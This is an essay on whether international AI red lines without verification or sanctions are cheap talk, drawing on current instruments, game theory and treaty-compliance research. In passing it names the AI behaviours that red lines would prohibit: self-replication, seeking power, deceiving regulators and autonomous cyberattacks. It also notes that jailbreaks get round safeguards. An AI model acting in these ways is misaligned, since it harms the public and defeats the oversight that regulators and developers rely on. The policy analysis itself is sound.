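# Whether unenforced international AI red lines are cheap talk

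## What an AI red line is, and what an unenforced one lacks

An international AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that states or developers (the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI models) agree never to permit. Several already exist on paper. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO called for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But under most international red lines, nobody is responsible for checking whether the parties keep their word, and there is no set consequence for a party that breaks it. Critics call such promises cheap talk, a term from game theory for a message that the sender can send without giving anything up, that binds nobody and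 that the listener can't check. People made the same complaint before AI about arms pledges, the outlawing of war and international law in general, so a good deal of theory and evidence bears on it.

### Uses and behaviours

The fullest public case for red lines comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's views, gives a similar definition but adds that the prohibitions are non-negotiable. The phrase "under any circumstances" matters most in the campaign's definition, because ordinary safety rules let an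 activity go ahead once somebody has taken adequate precautions, and a red line does not.

Some lines govern uses, meaning what people may do with a system. A ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI is of this kind. The software may be quite capable of issuing the order; the rule is addressed to the government that might let it. Other lines govern behaviours, meaning what a system must never do even when a user instructs it to. The standard example is self-replication, and it heads the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which leading scientists from several countries issued after a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their wording rules out any system that could copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve the step and help to carry it out. Their other four lines cover

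- actions by which a system unduly increases its own power and influence,
- substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction,
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and
- deception that makes designers or regulators misjudge whether a system could cross any of the other lines.

Red lines on use and red lines on behaviour can cover the same subject, such as impersonation. A line on use forbids a fraudster to direct a model to pose as somebody's relative, while a line on behaviour requires the developer to build a model that never claims to be human, whoever asks. Some red lines are harder to classify. The campaign's organisers list "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" under behaviours, although releasing a program is something people do.

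The distinction matters for enforcement because it settles who has to be watched, and when. A breach of a line on use is a decision in a ministry, an army or a firm, and it leaves the traces that decisions leave: orders, contracts, deployed equipment. A breach of a line on behaviour may happen inside a system whose makers never intended it. The OECD.AI post draws the consequence that fines and even criminal penalties come too late for the worst cases, since no penalty can deter an irreversible loss of human control. Developers would have to show before release that a system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before switching it on. Could they? For many current systems built on large language models, the post's answer is that they probably could not. The inner workings of the models are opaque, and people keep finding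 jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If that is right, then the checking of behavioural lines has a technical obstacle as well as a diplomatic one, and a treaty with an inspectorate would not remove it by itself. (Whether the lines have clear enough triggers to test against is a further dispute; copying is easier to define than "power-seeking".)

### Three properties that come apart

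People often ask whether a red line is "enforceable" as if that were one property. It is at least three.

A promise has legal force if it creates a legal obligation, which a nonbinding promise does not, whatever its political weight. Verification means that others check whether a party is doing what it promised. Sanctions are penalties for a breach, ranging from a fine to the loss of market access. A red line is unenforced when it has neither a way to detect breaches nor a penalty for them.

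A binding treaty can therefore be unenforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975 but has no verification body, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. A commitment can also be verified without being binding, as when a company under no legal duty lets outside auditors in. Sanctions depend on verification more than verification depends on sanctions. Without verification, a penalty will fall only on parties who confess or whose breaches come to light by chance, whereas detecting a breach lets other parties respond as they see fit, even if there is no formal penalty.

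The main instruments that advocates cite as existing red lines compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who agreed to it | Legal force | Verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | 193 member states | None | States report on their own progress | None |
| IDAIS Beijing statement (2024) | Individual scientists | None | None (the signers propose international audits) | None (the signers propose limits on market access) |
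| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 technology organisations | None | Companies publish their own frameworks; no duty to admit outside checkers | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Binding on parties | Parties report to one another and set up oversight at home | None at treaty level |
| Prohibitions in the EU AI Act (2024) | European Union | Binding | Public authorities supervise | Fines |

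Only the EU's prohibitions have all three properties, but they apply in one region, so they are enforceable legislation more than an international promise.

The instruments also differ in content. At Seoul, companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company picks its own threshold, and sufficient mitigation makes the risk tolerable again, so this is only a promise to draw a line. The Council of Europe convention similarly leaves each party to judge whether any use of AI calls for a moratorium or a ban, although advocates sometimes credit it with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights. UNESCO's text on social scoring and mass surveillance is worded as a real prohibition but has no legal force. Outside the EU, no instrument in the table combines an absolute prohibition with a binding obligation,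 let alone with inspectors.

About half of the IDAIS statement from Beijing is a plan for enforcing its red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they know what is being built within their borders. An international audit would check whether each country's rules meet the common standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result, which is in effect a trade sanction. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

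### What the Global Call asks for

The campaign launched on 22 September 2025, during the eightieth session of the UN General Assembly. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers, along with more than 90 organisations. They call on governments to agree on international red lines and have them operating by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories do not commit to particular lines. The organisers give examples but leave the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats. They report that six workshops in five countries all identified the same six areas of concern: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

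The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks enforceable limits through a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that auditors can use and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and impose severe penalties for violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could check both companies and countries.

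Their suggested route is much more modest. It includes a thematic brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, an endorsement of initial lines at the India summit of February 2026 and an outcome document from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. The organisers name two possible results for the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution "noting and welcoming these red lines and inviting negotiations", or a joint statement in which ministers of willing states launch negotiations on a binding treaty. Either would start a negotiation but contain no verification mechanism or penalty, and General Assembly resolutions of this sort do not bind states.

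Because of this gap, the charge of cheap talk applies to the text that states might sign before the treaty the signatories request, but not to the treaty itself. If negotiations stall, that text could be the only agreement for a long time.

### The position in December 2026

No international agreement of the kind the campaign demands appears to exist as of December 2026. Its organisers were still calling for one in July, and diplomacy in the autumn gave little reason to expect one. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety.

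The UN General Assembly has come closest to setting an AI red line in the area of nuclear weapons. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine opponents were France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which have nuclear weapons or are widely thought to. Most of the states that could cross this line therefore did not support it, and many of its supporters have no nuclear weapons.

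Washington's explanation of another vote in the same session helps explain the American vote, which seems odd given what the two presidents had agreed in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation as fearing that a broader resolution on military AI was a step towards "a global governance regime". On that reading, a government can accept the content of a red line and still reject the UN as the forum for it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build enforcement there.

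Work on autonomous weapons has moved even more slowly. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions to ask for the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later the Russian news site 72news.ru relayed a newspaper report that UN discussion of how to regulate AI-based weapons had been delayed until 2028 (*Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026).

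The latest vote was on AI governance, though it could easily be mistaken for one on red lines. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution that Russia had introduced with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The vote was 79 to 57, but reports differ on the abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade draft from the same meeting, which may be a coincidence or an error. With 47 abstentions, the total would be 183 votes, the same as on a draft about sand and dust storms. This is weak evidence for the higher figure, and the count remains unsettled.

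The draft does not set red lines. It supports the 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had agreed to set up in August 2025, as the UN reported at the time. Its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's role in discussing AI for development, ask for respect for human rights and leave out military uses. The states that voted against it were not rejecting prohibitions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union thought that it prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December.

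The vote is some evidence about the prospects for agreement. The Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue by consensus. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". In November, 57 states voted against a text that supported the same two bodies and contained no prohibition. Some of that opposition must be due to who sponsored the text. Still, if a text this mild divides the Assembly, agreement on a list of prohibitions with inspectors seems a remote prospect, and a declaration without inspectors looks like the most that states would sign soon.

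### The objection

A government or company that signs an unenforced red line promises never to let AI do a certain thing, but it gives up nothing by making that promise. If it breaks its word, probably nobody will find out, and there is no penalty if somebody does. Signing therefore leaves a party that wanted to cross the line with the same reasons to cross it, and a party that never wanted to cross it did not need the promise.

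Some critics conclude that unenforced red lines do not change conduct, because each party signs up only to what it already meant to do.

Others hold that unenforced red lines do harm. A developer can use a pledge for safety-washing, gaining a reputation for caution or heading off regulation without changing its conduct to match. Legislators who believe the problem is being handled may drop a bill that included penalties. Parties that keep their word may fall behind those that don't, and diplomats may spend years on a declaration instead of negotiating a treaty with inspectors.

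These two complaints conflict. A pledge gives cover only if somebody believes it, and a pledge that people believe has already changed what they expect of one another. A critic who thinks that red lines make regulators complacent therefore cannot also hold that they affect nobody. A defender who found one clear case in which an unenforced line changed conduct would refute the claim that such lines do nothing, but would still have to show that they do more good than harm.

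## When a costless promise can change behaviour

As a technical term, "cheap talk" leaves open whether anybody should believe a promise, whereas in everyday speech it implies that nobody should. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) expressly allows that such messages "may affect the listener's beliefs". Whether an unenforced red line changes conduct depends on what the parties want, and in some situations a promise alone is enough.

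Farrell and Rabin's simplest example is a firm with two posts to fill, one demanding and one easy. The candidate knows how able she is, but the firm does not. If she would be unhappy in the wrong post, she tells the truth, and the firm can act on what she says without checking it. If the demanding post pays so much more that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the firm learns nothing from her claim. Talking is free in both cases, but in the second the higher salary gives her a reason to lie.

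*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two sides' interests only partly overlap, the speaker may still be able to credibly report a range that contains the truth. Suppose that a developer knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a regulator considers all values equally likely. The developer would like the regulator to think the model is 0.1 safer than it is. The regulator couldn't trust an exact figure, because if it allowed for exaggeration, the developer would exaggerate more. But two rough messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can work. The regulator assumes about 0.15 if it hears the first and 0.65 if it hears the second. A developer whose model rates 0.2 would like the regulator to assume 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3". If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more,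 no message would carry any information. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected Crawford and Sobel's proof, but the theorem still holds.) Vague wording in a pledge may therefore be the most that its signers could credibly say, although signers who meant to evade the pledge would like vague wording too.

Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to make messages informative. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people normally start from what words mean and then ask whether to believe them. Still, cynicism about declarations can be self-confirming, because if every government ignores what others sign, none has much reason to be careful about what it signs.

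### A promise that changes nothing

A red line is a promise about the speaker's own future conduct, and Farrell and Rabin have two tests for whether to believe such a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker does best by keeping it once others believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is sincere. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, her message is self-committing because she wants company and will go where her friend expects her. It is also self-signalling because she gains nothing by sending her friend to a restaurant where she doesn't plan to eat.

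Rivals who would each like to cross a red line face a different situation, for which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A crosses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by crossing the red line. If B crosses, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by crossing. Crossing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both cross and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

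If A and B first sign a declaration, their payoffs stay the same. If B believes A and restrains itself, A gains 2 by breaking its word, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because A would want B to restrain itself whether or not A planned to do the same. The critics of red lines are therefore right that the promise alone changes nothing in this game.

People playing for small sums behave much as the model predicts. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), students in Barcelona played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player in each pair first sent the other a written statement of intent. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds, but both players then cooperated in only one of those 71. Farrell and Rabin cite earlier studies in which players at moderate stakes wanted to cooperate if the other player did, so the result may not hold for every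 group or sum.

### Repetition and the chance of detection

States and developers usually deal with one another more than once, so a breach now can leave a party worse off later. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly. Both restrain until somebody detects a breach, and then both cross in every later round. Others detect each breach with probability q, and for now there are no false alarms. Let the discount factor, δ, be the weight a party gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

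Permanent restraint is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A party that crosses once gets 5 immediately. From the next round on it gets 1 per round if others saw the breach, and 3 per round if they did not. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3]/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives 2δ(1 + q) ≥ 2, which is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

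Restraint holds at a discount factor of 0.5 or more if others see every breach, and at 0.8 or more if they see a quarter of breaches. If they see none, the factor would have to be 1, so restraint never holds, because no party values the future quite as highly as the present. The thresholds are the same for a party that plans to keep crossing the red line until it is caught.

The only penalty for a breach in this model is that the other side stops restraining itself, which is enough to deter patient parties if enough breaches come to light. Even without inspectors, q, the probability that a breach is detected, can still be above zero, because employees may leak and foreign intelligence services may be watching. Nobody has a good estimate of q for the AI red lines under discussion.

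Assuming that there are no false alarms makes the arrangement look more robust than it is. If a quarter of real breaches are detected, and an alarm also goes off in one round out of twenty when both sides meant to comply, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. Even above that threshold, a mistake will eventually end the cooperation. This matters for red lines on behaviour because a model can do something that its developer tried to prevent, and outsiders may see that as bad faith. Cooperation would survive mistakes better under milder punishments, but these also deter less.

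A declaration can also matter when the parties interact repeatedly. Permanent crossing by both sides remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the parties still need a way to reach restraint. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm will punish cheating, the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output for a while. Yet competition law discourages this sort of conversation, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments generally support the law. Such a policy would make little sense if unenforceable promises between rivals never affected their behaviour.

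### The assurance game and Aumann's objection

A developer might prefer not to build a dangerous capability if its competitors don't either, and cross the red line only for fear that they will. This is called an assurance game. Whether AI developers are actually in one is a separate and disputed question.

| | B restrains | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A crosses** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

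Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. On average, A gets 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from crossing the line. A therefore does at least as well by restraining itself if 4p is at least 2 + p, that is, if p is at least 2/3.

If A is 60 per cent confident that B will restrain, A expects 2.4 from restraining and 2.6 from crossing, so it crosses. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 although each wanted 4. At 70 per cent, each expects 2.8 from restraining and 2.7 from crossing, so both restrain. A declaration that raised confidence from 60 to 70 per cent would change what both sides do, without inspections or penalties. It would probably change nothing if confidence started at 20 per cent, and it would be unnecessary at 90 per cent, when both would already restrain.

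Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that a signature should not raise anybody's confidence in a game like this. If A means to cross, it gets 3 when B restrains and 2 when B crosses. It therefore gains from B's trust just as a sincere party does, so sincere and insincere parties will all sign. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, and on Aumann's argument it should leave B's doubts unchanged. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice.

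Charness tested the disagreement on students, whom he paired anonymously and at random in each round. One version of his game has the same two-thirds threshold as the table above. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21 per cent of rounds. When one player could first tell the other in writing what he or she intended to do, both cooperated in 84 per cent. Senders nearly always promised to cooperate, as Aumann would expect, but they also nearly always kept the promise.

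*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, an experiment by Clark and colleagues, gives Aumann more support. Both players sent messages, and Charness reports that the share of cooperative choices rose from 19 per cent without messages to 42 per cent with them. When both players had promised to cooperate, they kept the promise only half the time. They kept it 96 per cent of the time in a similar game where the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did. A motive to mislead seems to weaken a promise considerably without making it worthless.

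Charness also reversed the order, so that senders chose their move before writing the message. Behaviour then came closer to Aumann's prediction, and the results were not dramatically different from those of sessions without messages. If governments and companies resemble the students in this respect, which is a large assumption, a promise will have more effect when its signers have not yet made up their minds. Rivals learn very little when a state signs a ban on a system it has already decided to build.

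### Costly signals and audience costs

An act can show sincerity if only sincere actors would find it worth the cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to send such a costly signal. Sinking costs means incurring a cost now, whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops. A leader who ties hands instead arranges to incur a cost later, but only for breaking their word. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either sort of signal, though he finds it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds instalment costs, which fall due later whatever the signaller does, and reducible costs, which the signaller incurs at once but can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments all four mechanisms made signals more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs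 did so when the costs were low.

Making a promise public may be enough to constrain the leader who makes it. Fearon (1994) argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home (audience costs), and that democracies should therefore be able to signal more credibly than autocracies. If leaders also lose support for breaking a public promise to refrain from something, a publicly announced red line is not quite cheap talk.

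The evidence is mixed on whether voters punish leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out Or Backing In?*, cite Abraham Lincoln, who pledged in his first inaugural address not to invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson, who campaigned in 1916 on having kept America out of war. Both reversed course. Their survey experiment found that the public does punish leaders who do this. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment that found no such penalty, although it did find one for leaders who abandoned a threat. A red line resembles a promise to stay out more than it resembles a threat, so the failed replication counts against relying on voters to enforce it.

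Foreign audiences look somewhat more promising. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* surveyed Americans about imagined military build-ups by China and Japan, and found that a country that broke a commitment to peace lost credibility for its later commitments, especially if it was a rival. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) found that Americans cast as the target of a foreign threat correctly perceived that the leader making it would suffer at home for backing down. Both studies asked ordinary citizens about war scenarios, and officials judging a rival's AI programme may think differently. However, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that members of Israel's parliament did respond to both of Fearon's signals when judging a leader's resolve.

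Companies face a related difficulty. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's stated commitment to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on its own, because it would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour to do so. A signal that takes more resources to send might be convincing, but the developer may then fall behind its competitors.

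### Promises made before power changes hands

All of these mechanisms depend on the promising party facing roughly the same pressures when it has to keep the promise as when it made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case in which those pressures might change. It discusses how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. This amounts to a red line on use, and it is one of the hardest cases.

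They identify two problems. In the power-shift problem, the losses that make a promise credible today become trivial once the country that made it has grown far stronger. Other states normally hold a country to its word because they will meet it again and can punish it, but a country that had outgrown the international system might not care. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, an article whose abstract describes a survey of Americans about an imagined dispute with China, makes the general point that greater power strengthens threats and undermines assurances. In the repeated game, if crossing the red line alone yielded 21 instead of 5, restraint would need a discount factor of 0.9 even with perfect detection. If the party that crossed became too strong to punish, no discount factor would be high enough to sustain restraint.

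In the type-shift problem, a government's intentions change over time. It may be sincere when it signs, but officials leave, their successors want other things, and the prospect of dominance may corrupt those who stay. Even a signal that perfectly reveals a government's intentions today is weak evidence of what a later government will intend.

Sunk costs do little to solve the power-shift problem, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it will accept any cost the restrained state accepts. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would be large enough either, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if America seemed to benefit. They are more optimistic about reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it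 broke its word, but the sums might have to be enormous. They treat private diplomatic assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk.

They do not conclude that such assurances are worthless. Adversaries may be unsure whether AI can deliver such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would abuse it. If so, reassurance only has to bring their fear below the level at which they would start a preventive war, much as a declaration in the assurance game only has to raise confidence above two thirds. Regular diplomacy also gives them new evidence about intentions, which helps with the type-shift problem.

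How far this applies depends on the red line. Introducing social scoring gives a government no power to escape its neighbours' reaction, but a developer that let a system improve itself without human approval might gain such power, or might at least believe it could.

### The objection as an argument

With these pieces, the charge that an unenforced red line restrains nobody comes down to four premises.

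1. The promise costs a party nothing, whether it keeps it or breaks it.
2. Crossing the line pays better than restraint, whatever the others do.
3. Breaches go unseen.
4. Breaches that others do see go unpunished.

If all four premises are true, the promise gives nobody a reason to act differently. The first premise is not enough on its own, though critics often argue as if it were. The job candidate's words were costless, and the firm could still rely on them. The second premise matters much more to the argument, because it turns the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

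A critic who has established the first two premises needs only one of the other two, that breaches would go undetected or that they would provoke no response. Nobody can punish a hidden breach, and detection doesn't deter anyone if no response follows. The third premise, that breaches would go undetected, is more damaging to a defender because audience costs also depend on somebody finding out. Showing that the agreement has no inspectors or listed penalties doesn't establish either premise, since a leak can expose a breach and rivals can retaliate without a treaty's permission.

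Where breaches stay hidden, a defender of unenforced red lines has to dispute the second premise, but showing that it is false is not enough. The premise is false for a government that would keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands whatever its rivals did, yet the promise does not change that government's conduct. The defender has to show that some parties would restrain themselves if they trusted the others, but do not yet trust them enough.

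## What research on treaties says about promises without enforcement

Defenders of unenforced red lines need examples of promises that restrained parties who would otherwise have crossed the line. Governments sign many treaties and seem to keep most of them, but a treaty can look effective because governments promise only what they already meant to do. Political scientists have argued for three decades about how large this selection effect is.

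### Shallow and deep commitments

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use an imaginary school board member to illustrate the problem. She wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. Orchestras in her district now rehearse 75 per cent less. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but she hasn't considered that orchestras that rehearse less might choose easier pieces.

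Governments also choose how much their treaties require. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and shallow if it doesn't. In their view, states mostly comply without enforcement because most treaties are shallow, and a state gains little by breaking a treaty that requires little of it. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

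Downs and colleagues support this with a repeated game much like the one in the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.95. Two states that would otherwise each set tariffs at 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but a cut of more than about 37 per cent doesn't hold even if the punishment lasts for ever. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general point is that deeper promises need stronger penalties. Those penalties need not come from a court or an inspectorate, and they suspect that retaliation by the states themselves often works best.

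World trade fits the argument fairly well. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government could veto a ruling against itself, and members used the formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s and set up the World Trade Organization, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. In contrast, most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 came before governments ratified it.

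Oil tankers are a more instructive case for AI. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would no longer fill oil tanks with seawater and flush the mixture out. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Port officials could check a ship's certificate and detain any ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because breaches became visible and costly at the same time, it is unclear from this case which change mattered more, although Downs and colleagues think visibility alone would not have been enough.

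They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This helps defenders of red lines less than it might seem to. A deep promise without enforcement may hold because the parties stop wanting to break it, but then the promise itself is only a small part of the reason they comply.

### Why governments break their word

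Downs and colleagues were replying to what they call the managerial school, whose members treat treaty breaches as problems to solve together rather than offences to punish. Two of its leading members, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes, say in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments have a general propensity to comply. They admit that this is an assumption and that nobody can verify it by counting. As an example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

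Their reasons for the assumption are mostly about how governments work. Officials have little time and find it easier to follow an existing rule than to keep recalculating the national interest. An official who proposes an outright breach has to persuade colleagues who can point to the rule. Years of negotiation also shape how a government sees its interests, and most governments feel some obligation to obey the law.

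Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely break treaties deliberately. More often, they fail to comply because the wording is vague, the required changes take time, or the government cannot deliver what it promised. A state that promises to reduce sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent doesn't produce most of the gas itself. It has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, money and expertise, so punishing it for falling short would achieve little.

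Downs and colleagues respond by citing breaches that look deliberate. When the European Community subsidised wheat flour and pasta in breach of GATT, hardly anyone claimed to have misunderstood what other members expected. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions broke catch limits for years, although the richer states among them could have monitored their own fleets. They saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other countries' boats would probably ignore the limits. This is the fear that prevents cooperation in an assurance game, and agreeing to catch limits did not remove it.

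The managerial school gives unenforced red lines less support than one might expect. Its members distrust sanctions but rely heavily on openness. In a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate breach even if no sanction followed. A red line that nobody monitors lacks that deterrent too. Chayes and Chayes also allow that governments sometimes sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. The two camps disagree much more about penalties than about the need for monitoring.

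### What signing added at the IMF

The best-known attempt to measure the selection effect concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the Fund's treaty, members can promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as buying imports. A government short of foreign currency may want to break that promise. The Fund does not directly reward members for signing or punish them for staying out. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that governments sign to reassure markets and keep the promise because breaking it would damage their reputation.

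Simmons's data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and other members in 76 per cent. Much of that gap reflects differences in economic circumstances. After allowing for the differences she could measure, Simmons found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to ask when the change happened. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before they did so. This is what one would expect from the way the Fund works. Its officials usually urge a member to lift its restrictions first and to sign afterwards, so a signature may certify a reform that has already taken place.

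von Stein suspected that something unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, made countries both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. Her statistical model estimates together which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions and which non-signatories do. It also allows the unexplained part of a country's inclination to sign to be correlated with the unexplained part of its inclination to restrict. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53. Countries that were keener to sign than their measured circumstances would predict were also more reluctant to impose restrictions. She concluded that the legal commitment had "little constraining power" of its own.

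Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They put von Stein's estimate at 13 points, about half the original 27, but attribute most of the drop to changes she made to the model other than her correction for selection. When they removed only that correction, the estimate for countries a year past their last restriction rose by just 3 points, to 16. They also argue that one of von Stein's variables identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable however much data there is.

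They then tried matching, pairing first-time signatories with countries that had not signed but had restricted payments in the same number of the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and openness to foreign capital. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43. But matching assumes that the paired countries have no important unmeasured differences, which von Stein doubted.

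Simmons and Hopkins also object that a treaty can both screen and constrain. It may attract only governments that mean to comply and still hold them to it later, when circumstances tempt them to stop. They add that if a government lifts restrictions in preparation for signing, the treaty deserves some credit. Von Stein had anticipated this last argument, noting that signatories relapsed somewhat after the year of signing, which is odd for governments trying to build a reputation. Von Stein also found that future signatories differed from countries that never signed, even long before the signing.

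Signing probably had some effect, though nobody has established how much, which modestly supports the view that a promise can matter without formal penalties. But the Fund consults its members every year, and importers soon notice when they can't pay their suppliers. Markets can punish a breach because they find out about it, whereas a breach of an AI red line may go undetected.

### Empty promises on human rights

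Human rights treaties resemble unenforced red lines more closely in that when a government tortures its own citizens, other governments usually lose little and have little reason to retaliate.

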